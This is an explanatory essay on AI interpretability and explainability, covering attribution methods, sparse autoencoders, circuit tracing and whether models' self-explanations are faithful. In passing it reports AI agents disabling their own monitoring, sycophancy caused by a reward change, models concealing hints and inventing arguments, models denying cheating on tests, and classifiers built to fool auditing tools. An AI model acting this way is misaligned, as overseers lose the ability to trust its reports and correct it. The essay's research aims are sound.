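Much analytic AI is trained in the same way as generative AI, although people often assume that analytic AI was transparent and that the mystery arrived with generative AI. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could easily be read as supporting that assumption. Amodei wrote that when a generative system summarises a financial document, for example, its makers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level", why it picks one word over another or sometimes gets something wrong. He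 called this fundamentally different from traditional software, but he was contrasting generative AI with programs that people write by hand, such as a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver, and not with analytic AI.

Large analytic systems were opaque well before chatbots became popular. The philosopher Andreas Matthias was already describing neural networks as black boxes in 2004. Creel reports that teams building neural networks for medical diagnosis often could not give reasons for the networks' decisions, and that doctors avoided diagnostic aids that came without explanations, even when these had been shown to reduce errors. At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists were considering deep learning for a clearly analytic task, choosing which particle collisions to keep in a process that discards all but about 100 of every 600 million. Some called the prospect "a nightmare"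 because they would be unable to reconstruct why the software had discarded a collision.

A more recent case is a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. The company Prima Mente built this classifier on top of Pleiades, its seven-billion-parameter model of human DNA, and trained it on samples from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis. The classifier did about as well as the leading tests based on proteins in the blood. Its performance did not show what the diagnoses were based on, so researchers at Goodfire investigated. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that nine internal features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and that all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments in the blood. The researchers had expected the classifier to depend mainly on methylation, a chemical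 marking of DNA that earlier research had linked to the disease.

The researchers then used their finding to build a readable model, fitting a logistic regression, the same form of model as the bank's scorecard, to eleven measurements of fragment length. In a separate group of 25 people, it ranked a random patient above a random healthy person 78% of the time, though with so few people the 95% interval runs from 56% to 95%. Even if the readable model predicts well, that doesn't prove that the original works the same way. The researchers learned what drove the predictions, but not whether it was a good reason for a diagnosis. Goodfire cautions that fragment length might reflect the disease or something incidental, such as how the samples were collected.

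Pleiades also fits the common story badly because its diagnosis is an analytic output from a model that is also generative. Prima Mente first trained it to predict the next token in DNA sequences, much as developers train language models on text, and it can generate realistic sequences. A model's size, and whether people wrote its rules or training produced them, are much better guides to its opacity than whether its output is generative or analytic.

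Generative AI makes the old problem harder. An applicant who is refused can simply ask why they weren't approved, because approval is the one obvious alternative. But a letter could have been written in countless other ways, so someone has to choose a more specific question, such as why the draft gives the address as the reason and not the debts. There are also many more possible causes. The scorecard uses only two numbers, while any phrase in the prompt, or any token the model had already written, may have influenced the letter.

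Random sampling fully explains why one draft gives the debts as the reason and the next gives the address, but that explanation helps nobody. It would be more useful for the bank to ask why the model gave "address" a probability of 0.11 at all. An officer may also be tempted to ask the writing assistant why it mentioned the address, which isn't possible with a scorecard. The assistant will reply fluently whether or not its answer has anything to do with what happened.

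### "Even data scientists cannot explain it"

People often support the claim that AI outputs are inexplicable by saying that even data scientists can't explain them, but it matters which data scientists they mean. The bank's own data scientists have probably never seen the parameters of the outside company's model, so their failure to explain its outputs may show only that they lack access.

The admissions of researchers who study these models for a living carry more weight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) quotes Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University, who compares the work to growing a tomato plant, which one can water and weed around without knowing how it works. Amodei's statement is another such admission, though he had an interest in making it. His essay argued for more research into the insides of models, and Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial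 advantage from that research. Still, a chief executive has little to gain from exaggerating ignorance of the company's own product. His claim is also limited to understanding "at a specific or precise level", and the same essay describes several things that researchers had already found out about how models reach their answers.

There is also evidence that data scientists can misread even an explainable model. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), a study for the CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Kaur, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. Participants used two tools. One fits a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each fact and is almost as readable as a scorecard. The other, SHAP, estimates how much each fact contributed to the output of a model that may itself be unreadable. The researchers planted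 faults in the data, such as missing ages filled in with the average, to see whether the tools helped people catch them. Many participants trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

This study dealt with tables of data and predates the wide use of chatbots, so it can't show how today's specialists would do with a language model. But it complicates the slogan, because the additive model's workings were fully visible. When a trained professional misreads one of its curves, the problem is the lack of expertise Burrell describes, and better teaching or better charts might fix it. A later paper, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han, Gu and colleagues, 2022), reported a different difficulty: explanation methods often disagree about the same output, and practitioners often choose between them using improvised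 rules of thumb. So a data scientist may well produce an explanation, but it is harder to establish whether it is the right one.

### Explanations at different levels

People who can't explain an output in one way can often explain it in another. At least four kinds of inquiry into the false letter about addresses are possible, and different people can carry them out.

| Level | A question about the letter | Who can investigate | How |
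| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Did the bank's standing instructions encourage the assistant to supply a reason at any cost? | The bank | Reword them and count the false reasons again |
| Input | Did the address history in the pasted application set it off? | The bank or the loan officer | Delete that line and count again |
| Training | Did the developer reward answers that sound complete? | The outside company | Compare versions of the model from before and after a change in training |
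| Internal computation | Which calculations raised the probability of "address"? | Researchers with access to the parameters | Change activity inside the network and see what happens to the word |

The bank could test whether the address history in the prompt causes the false reasons. At a temperature of 0.5, about 105 of every 1,000 drafts gave the applicant's address as the reason. The bank could delete the address history, generate another 1,000 drafts and count again. If the number fell to two or three, the bank would know what had set off most of the false reasons and how to prevent them, without having learned anything about the inside of the network. If the number barely changed, the bank would have ruled out one explanation in an afternoon.

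When developers publish accounts of their own failures, they mostly give these more modest kinds of explanation. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, apologised and blamed instructions that had been active for about 16 hours. Staff had identified the problem instructions by experiment. One was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

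OpenAI traced a different failure to training. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and some rash plans. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on whether users gave answers a thumbs up or down. OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Staff first edited the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then began to withdraw the update on April 28.

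OpenAI offered this account as its best assessment, not as a proof, but it was good enough to act on and identified decisions that people had made and could make differently. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard University, would probably go further. Quanta Magazine (2025) quotes Saphra as saying that someone who doesn't understand a model's origins doesn't "understand why anything works". But a user whom ChatGPT had encouraged to stop taking a medicine would learn from OpenAI's account only why the model had become more agreeable in general, not why it wrote that sentence to them.

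Sometimes the developer has no adequate explanation at any level. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had no satisfying explanation for some of its agents' behaviour, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Investigators can then study the network itself. Emmanuel Ameisen, who does this work at Anthropic, compared it to biology on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*. Researchers see which parts of the model become active in different contexts, guess what one of them does, and switch it off to see whether the behaviour stops.

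## What explanation methods recover about an output

Most explanation software estimates how much each input, such as a fact about an applicant, raised or lowered a score, usually by changing the inputs and recording what the model returns. Engineers developed these attribution methods mainly for analytic models that are too complicated to read, like Pratama and Tseng's most accurate credit model. Mechanistic interpretability, a newer line of research, examines the calculations between input and output, often in language models.

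### Dividing a score among the inputs

SHAP, the best-known attribution method, comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members when some of them do better together than apart. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied his method to predictive models in 2017 with SHAP, one of the tools that Kaur and colleagues saw data scientists misread. SHAP treats the facts about the applicant as the team members, and the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline as the winnings.

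Suppose a model puts a typical borrower's chance of default at 0.10. Fact A, a few missed payments, would raise that to 0.20 by itself, and fact B, a large loan, would raise it to 0.14. An applicant with both gets 0.30. How much credit each fact gets depends on which one the analyst adds first:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
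| B, then A | 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16 | 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.07 |

A fact's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, so A gets 0.13 and B gets 0.07. Together they make up the whole difference of 0.20. Separately, the two facts add only 0.10 and 0.04. The other 0.06 appears only when both are present, and the rule gives half of it to each. With $n$ facts, the formula is

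$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all the facts, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out fact $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when the model knows only the facts in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before $i$.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable facts get equal credit, a fact that never changes the score gets nothing, and the credits for the sum of two scores are the sums of the credits for each. For the neuron that computes $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, where each input seemed to account for the whole output, the rule gives each input half the credit.

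A credit model can't receive "only the facts in $S$", because it needs a number for every input. The software fills the gaps with other borrowers' data, so the result depends on which borrowers it uses. Some of the combinations may be absurd, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job. The work also grows quickly with the number of facts. The bank's eleven facts form 2,048 groups, but a hundred would form about $10^{30}$, so the software would have to estimate the values from a sample.

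Shapley values can mislead an applicant who wants to know what to change. Suppose the bank refuses anyone above 0.22. Subtracting B's Shapley value of 0.07 from 0.30 leaves 0.23, which suggests that asking for a smaller loan wouldn't help. But the model gives 0.20 to an applicant with A alone, so the bank would approve the smaller loan.

Shapley values don't identify causes in the world either. A gets 0.13 whether missed payments lead to default or an illness leads to both. Shapley values also can't show that the decision was right. If the missed payments are on the applicant's file by mistake, the method will still divide the resulting score in the same way.

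Other methods divide the same score differently. A simple one removes each fact in turn from the full application, which credits A with 0.16 and B with 0.10. These credits total 0.26, which is more than the amount being divided. The arithmetic is correct in both methods, but "how much did this fact matter?" has several reasonable meanings. This probably explains part of the disagreement between methods that Krishna and colleagues documented, though approximation errors add to it.

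A company could also exploit the way these tools work. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case, and SHAP both test a model on artificial cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that sorted real people by race but detected many of the artificial cases and applied a harmless rule to them. This often hid the use of race from both tools, so an auditor who had only the attributions could have passed a racist model.

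### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants lenders and courts to use models that people can read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues that a separate explanation of a black box model must sometimes be wrong about it. If the explanation matched the model in every case, it would be a readable model that could replace the original. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a refused applicant can't tell which group they are in.

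Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. COMPAS can use more than 130 factors, but a short rule was about as accurate on the same defendants. The rule predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

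Pratama and Tseng's readable credit model wrongly declined many more good borrowers than their best black box did, but it was a plain logistic regression, which can only give each fact a fixed weight. A generalised additive model, which fits a separate curve for each fact, might have closed much of the gap, so the results may not be strong evidence against Rudin. A bank that hasn't tried one isn't in a good position to claim that it needed a black box for accuracy. If a large gap remained, though, several hundred people would be denied loans for the sake of readability, and I doubt that many of them would accept that.

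Rudin's argument doesn't extend to open-ended writing, because nobody has built a language model that people can read like a scorecard. But the bank doesn't need open-ended writing to state a reason. Its software could insert the largest contribution from the scorecard into a fixed template. The letter would be duller, but anyone could trace its reason to a formula.

### Why attribution fits generated text poorly

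Attribution methods divide a number among the parts of the input, but a letter has no obvious number to divide. Each token in the letter has its own probability, so for a 500-token prompt and a 100-token letter, an analyst could compute 50,000 separate attribution scores without knowing which to examine. The probability of the whole letter is a single number, but it depends largely on harmless wording choices, such as "we regret" over "we are sorry".

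The letter's own words also become inputs as the model writes. An analyst who asks what made "address" probable may learn that the preceding words, "because of your", contributed a lot, which is true but doesn't help. The decisive calculation may have happened before the model wrote those words, since Ameisen told O'Reilly that models often determine what they will write several tokens in advance.

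It is also unclear what leaving out a word should mean. An analyst can replace an applicant's number of missed payments with the average, but there is no average word. Deleting "not" from an instruction reverses it, and deleting words at random produces broken text unlike most of the model's training data.

Attribution works better if the analyst narrows the question. For the false letter, the number to divide could be

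$$\log p(\text{address}) - \log p(\text{debts})$$

at the point where the draft states its reason, and the inputs could be whole lines of the pasted application. With 12 lines, 4,096 versions of the prompt cover every combination. The bank would learn which lines favoured "address" over "debts", but not how the network turned a line about the applicant's home into a claim about the bank's reasons.

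### From neurons to features

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer that last question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes three steps for reverse-engineering a network: splitting it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals.

Neurons are the obvious parts, but many of them respond to several things that seem unrelated, like the image neuron that fired for animal faces and the fronts of cars. For years the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a 2023 blog post, illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. With invented concepts, the combinations could be:

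| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Debts | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Address | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Income | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Age | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To detect a concept, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in the concept's row and adds the results. If the text is only about debts, the neurons' values are 0.31 and 0.95. The reading for debts is then 1, and no other reading is above 0.31, so a threshold can filter the others out. If the text is about both debts and age, the values for the two concepts add up to 0.62 and 0. The readings for debts and age are then only 0.19 each, while the reading for missed payments, which the text never mentions, is 0.62. Superposition therefore works only if the concepts that share neurons rarely occur together. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so a network could meet this condition.

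If networks do store concepts this way, researchers have to recover the combinations, which they call features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that they train for this purpose. It takes the list of neuron values $x$, converts it into a much longer list of feature values $f$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights to reduce

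$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each moment with only a few active features. In the example above, it would ideally replace two confusing neurons with five clear features.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. A human rater gave each neuron or feature a score out of 14 for how well an explanation fitted it. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis, and the median feature scored 12. Anthropic later found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When its researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model described itself as the bridge, which is better evidence of what the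 feature does than a list of texts that activate it.

### Tracing a circuit

A feature is only one part of the path from the prompt to the output word, and explaining the output requires the whole path. In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for finding such paths, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The researchers first train a stand-in for the model's layers of neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the neurons will pass on to later layers. They run a prompt through it and hold fixed the attention pattern, which is the record of which earlier tokens each token draws on. For that one prompt, each feature's influence on the next can then be calculated by multiplication and addition, much like the terms in the bank's scorecard. The researchers then discard the weak influences, group similar features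 and draw the rest as a graph.

Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the probability of "Austin". It also showed a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model partly worked out the state first and partly relied on a memorised association between the two cities.

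The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had been irrelevant, the model should have kept answering "Austin". The couplet experiment with "rabbit" and "habit" used the same kind of test.

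Published traces cover much less than these examples suggest. The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from those successes. Even then, they captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and nobody has reliably measured how large that fraction is. The stand-in picked the same next token as the original model only about half the time. For single prompts, the researchers correct the stand-in with error terms, which make the totals match but explain nothing. Because they hold attention fixed, a graph can't show why the model drew on one earlier token and not another. The bank could want to know exactly that if the assistant used the address line when it should have used the decision.

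Other teams can use the method on small models. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a stand-in for GPT-2 Small, an early model with 36,864 neurons. The stand-in has 589,824 features, or 16 for every neuron. Researchers therefore have to train a stand-in with many more parts than the layers it replaces before they can explain anything.

### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

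By 2025 many researchers doubted the features themselves, partly because of older evidence. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activity at one point in a language model, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The activity the autoencoder loses evidently matters, and an odd word in a letter could come from it.

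According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no clear connection to God. Autoencoders can even find features that look interpretable in networks whose weights are still random. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes on a Stanford University website, points out that autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, which tests how well methods detect and control concepts in language models.

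Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin that he no longer expected to reverse-engineer models fully. He thought picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be useful if other techniques filled the gaps. That December, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems on which it could measure progress.

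In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with autoencoder features. They traced circuits directly through the neurons, without training a second model to stand in for the original. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. On questions like the one about Dallas, small groups of neurons handled separate steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing their activity changed the answer.

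This reduces the work of tracing and removes one source of error, since the parts under study belong to the model. It doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning, because a circuit can consist of a few neurons that all have other functions elsewhere.

### The dispute over neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the standard examples. On this account, neurons mostly group related things, and researchers had overlooked the relation, as they had with the image neuron for pointed shapes. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a later revision to the essay clarifies that this neuron still detects cats and cars, which share a V shape. Other neurons branch out during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do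 it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata also thinks the old image model's design made some of its neurons hard to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense when researchers first studied them. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of them did.

Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit that roughly 90% of "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one clear job. Neurons in newer models can take negative as well as positive values, and each sign is one pole, so a neuron with one clear job at each pole may have two jobs. About 7% of poles had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on what counts as one thing and on whether weak activity counts. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages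 and to steam engines.

That flexibility is the argument's weak point. thezvi quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that fired on "pr", on scrambled-looking strings from web addresses and on some Bengali. The strings turned out to encode "pr" words, so there was a real pattern. But a determined reader can find a theme in almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account, makes up a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and suggests the common factor could be that Italy produces them all. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda complained that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed.

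A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts what the neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which made the task easier than telling a passage about the *Titanic* from one about the *Lusitania*. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with activity simulated from its description. Where the neuron fired strongly, this reversed 73% of the repairable damage. They also concluded that some neurons really do have several unrelated meanings.

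Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model pushes the output towards the token "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer John. The two triggers are unrelated, but the neuron's effect is easy to state. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is better support for Cammarata's practical conclusion that researchers can study neurons directly than for the claim that each neuron has one meaning.

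The number of neurons to explain remains a problem. Tigges and colleagues' model sends each token through a few of its many groups of neurons, or "experts". They could silence the weakest 92.2% of the activity in those experts with only a 2.9% rise in the model's loss. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss for 23 open models. Within each family of ordinary models, the larger ones needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

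Explaining a letter of 100 tokens would then mean accounting for nearly 29 million neuron activations, and because the 2.9% is an average, it could hide a large change in one unusual token. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. This need not contradict Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could know the main topic of most neurons while understanding little about how they work together.

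Nanda's objection about combinations, which Hindustan Times reported, applies here. Among 286,000 active neurons there are about 41 billion pairs, and many more groups of three. Even a correct description of every individual neuron cannot rule out a harmful combination.

The objection is strongest against anyone who wants a guarantee about future outputs. Researchers could promise that the writing assistant will never invent a reason only if they understood nearly everything that could influence the reasons it gives. They can explain a single false letter with just the calculations that favoured "address" over "debts", which may involve a few hundred neurons. They could still miss a second path, like the direct one from Dallas to Austin, but they can test for that by silencing the neurons they found. If "address" stays almost as probable as before, their explanation is incomplete.

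### What the methods can now explain

Explanation methods mostly help with two of the four levels of explanation for the false letter, input and internal computation, and they do so much better for analytic AI than for generative AI.

| Level | The loan score | The generated letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Exact for a scorecard. For a complex model, the answer depends on the method and the baseline. | Workable for a narrow contrast, such as "address" over "debts" |
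| Internal computation | Open to view in a scorecard. For a neural network, researchers can sometimes find the main factors. | Partial traces for some prompts, which researchers can test by intervening |

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of models before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in the models. The same neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for that purpose.

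The bank can test its instructions and the inputs on its own if the outside company lets it see token probabilities or generate enough drafts to estimate them. Only the outside company, or researchers it gives access to, could trace how its model came to favour "address".

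## What a model's own account of its reasons is worth

Tracing a network takes specialists, but the loan officer can ask the writing assistant why it gave the applicant's address as the reason. The assistant might reply that frequent moves can suggest financial instability. A lender could well reason that way, so the officer may be satisfied with the answer.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to people. It can be one without the other. "Letters in my training text often mention an address at this point" might be faithful, but few applicants would accept it as a reason. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they have to test faithfulness with indirect measures, which sometimes give conflicting results.

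There is reason to doubt a model's explanation of its own prediction even before testing it. As *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues, the model generates the explanation the same way it generates other text, without any separate information about how it made the prediction.

Models can give an account of themselves at several points:

| Kind of account | When the model writes it | What it might contain |
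| --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasoning | Before the letter | "The application includes an address history, and lenders value stability." |
| Justification | After the letter, when the officer asks why | "I mentioned the address because frequent moves can suggest instability." |
| Report on internal states | When the officer asks about the model itself | "I was already going to write 'address' when I began that sentence." |

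Reasoning that the model writes before the letter can shape it, because the model uses that reasoning to predict the letter's tokens, but a justification written afterward can't have affected what the letter says.

### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested language models' written reasoning by planting a bias in the prompt, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). For example, they attributed an answer to an authority figure or arranged the answers in a pattern. These cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

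Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* measured how often models disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models learned to use the hints more, but mentioned them less than 2% of the time and often wrote false arguments for the wrong answers.

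Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with hints towards a wrong answer picked at random. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer in the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was only 35.5% for the hint about an earlier conversation.

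DeepSeek-R1 took part in both studies, and the rate at which it acknowledged hints rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge matters. For the professor hint, Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while a second procedure, which automatically accepted phrases such as "the professor believes", found one in 97.3% of the same cases. No single one of these percentages should therefore be quoted as the rate at which models disclose their reasons.

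People who read only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence but suppress mention of it in their answers. However, the prompts asked for a choice between four options, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

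Leaving out a hint is also different from inventing a reason. Exame reports that Zaman and Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence a model's written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were rated faithful by other measures. If a hint leads a model to an argument and the argument leads to the answer, the written reasoning is incomplete but not necessarily fake.

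The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests suggesting that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do.

### Justifications after the fact

Researchers can check a model's justification more directly if they have traced how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using circuit tracing. The model answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got that answer, it described the usual school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

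The trace instead showed one path through the network estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit. If the total is near 92 and ends in 5, it's probably 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic.

The model's account is still a valid proof that the answer is 95, which is all a pupil needs for help with homework. It is a problem for someone who wants to know how the model works, perhaps to predict where it will go wrong. The letter is a worse case than the sum because its claim about the address is false, and no justification can make it true.

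Some accounts do match the trace. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, the researchers found internal features for the step it described, the square root of 64. But when the prompt asked for the cosine of a large number and suggested an answer, Claude worked backwards from that answer to find steps that would lead to it. Without a suggestion, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no evidence of. This last finding is less certain than the others because the method captures only part of the model's computation.

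Researchers can also know the true cause of an output by planting it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted sentences into models' written reasoning, such as an instruction to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The planted reasoning changed the outputs, and the models didn't disclose it. Models can be unreliable even about what they did, which is usually easier to report than why they did it. The Decoder reports that when the AI Security Institute asked models whether they had cheated on its cybersecurity tests, they didn't consistently admit it.

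A column in Mint concludes that a model's explanation of itself is merely "something designed to sound like one". For yes-or-no decisions, this is too harsh. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar person who differed in at most two facts, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects, on balance:

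$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 6 of the 20 possible percentage points, or 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11% to 37%.

Much of this help didn't depend on the model explaining its own answer, however. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. A model's explanation of its own decision seems to contain some information that another model's explanation lacks, but the other model's explanation is nearly as useful.

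Some explanations were badly wrong. Between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered the car into the men.

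The bank could run a similar test by asking the model to name a change that would alter its output, then making that change. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the change worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling of model size. But Young found no strong link between size and faithfulness, so it would be unwise to assume that larger models will solve the problem. Training may help more. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) improved models' explanations by training the models on one-word explanations from an attribution method, though these examples were only as faithful as that method.

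### Reports on internal states

If a model reports that it was "already going to write 'address'", researchers usually cannot tell whether that is true. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, addressed this problem by creating the internal state that the model was asked to report. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity on a prompt about one word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity on prompts about other words, which gave a list of numbers representing the word. Lindsey then added these numbers to the model's activity during a different conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

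At the most effective injection strength and location, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and identified the word about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A reply counted as a success only if it reported the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. Models can therefore report some internal states accurately, although Claude failed on most trials with an injection.

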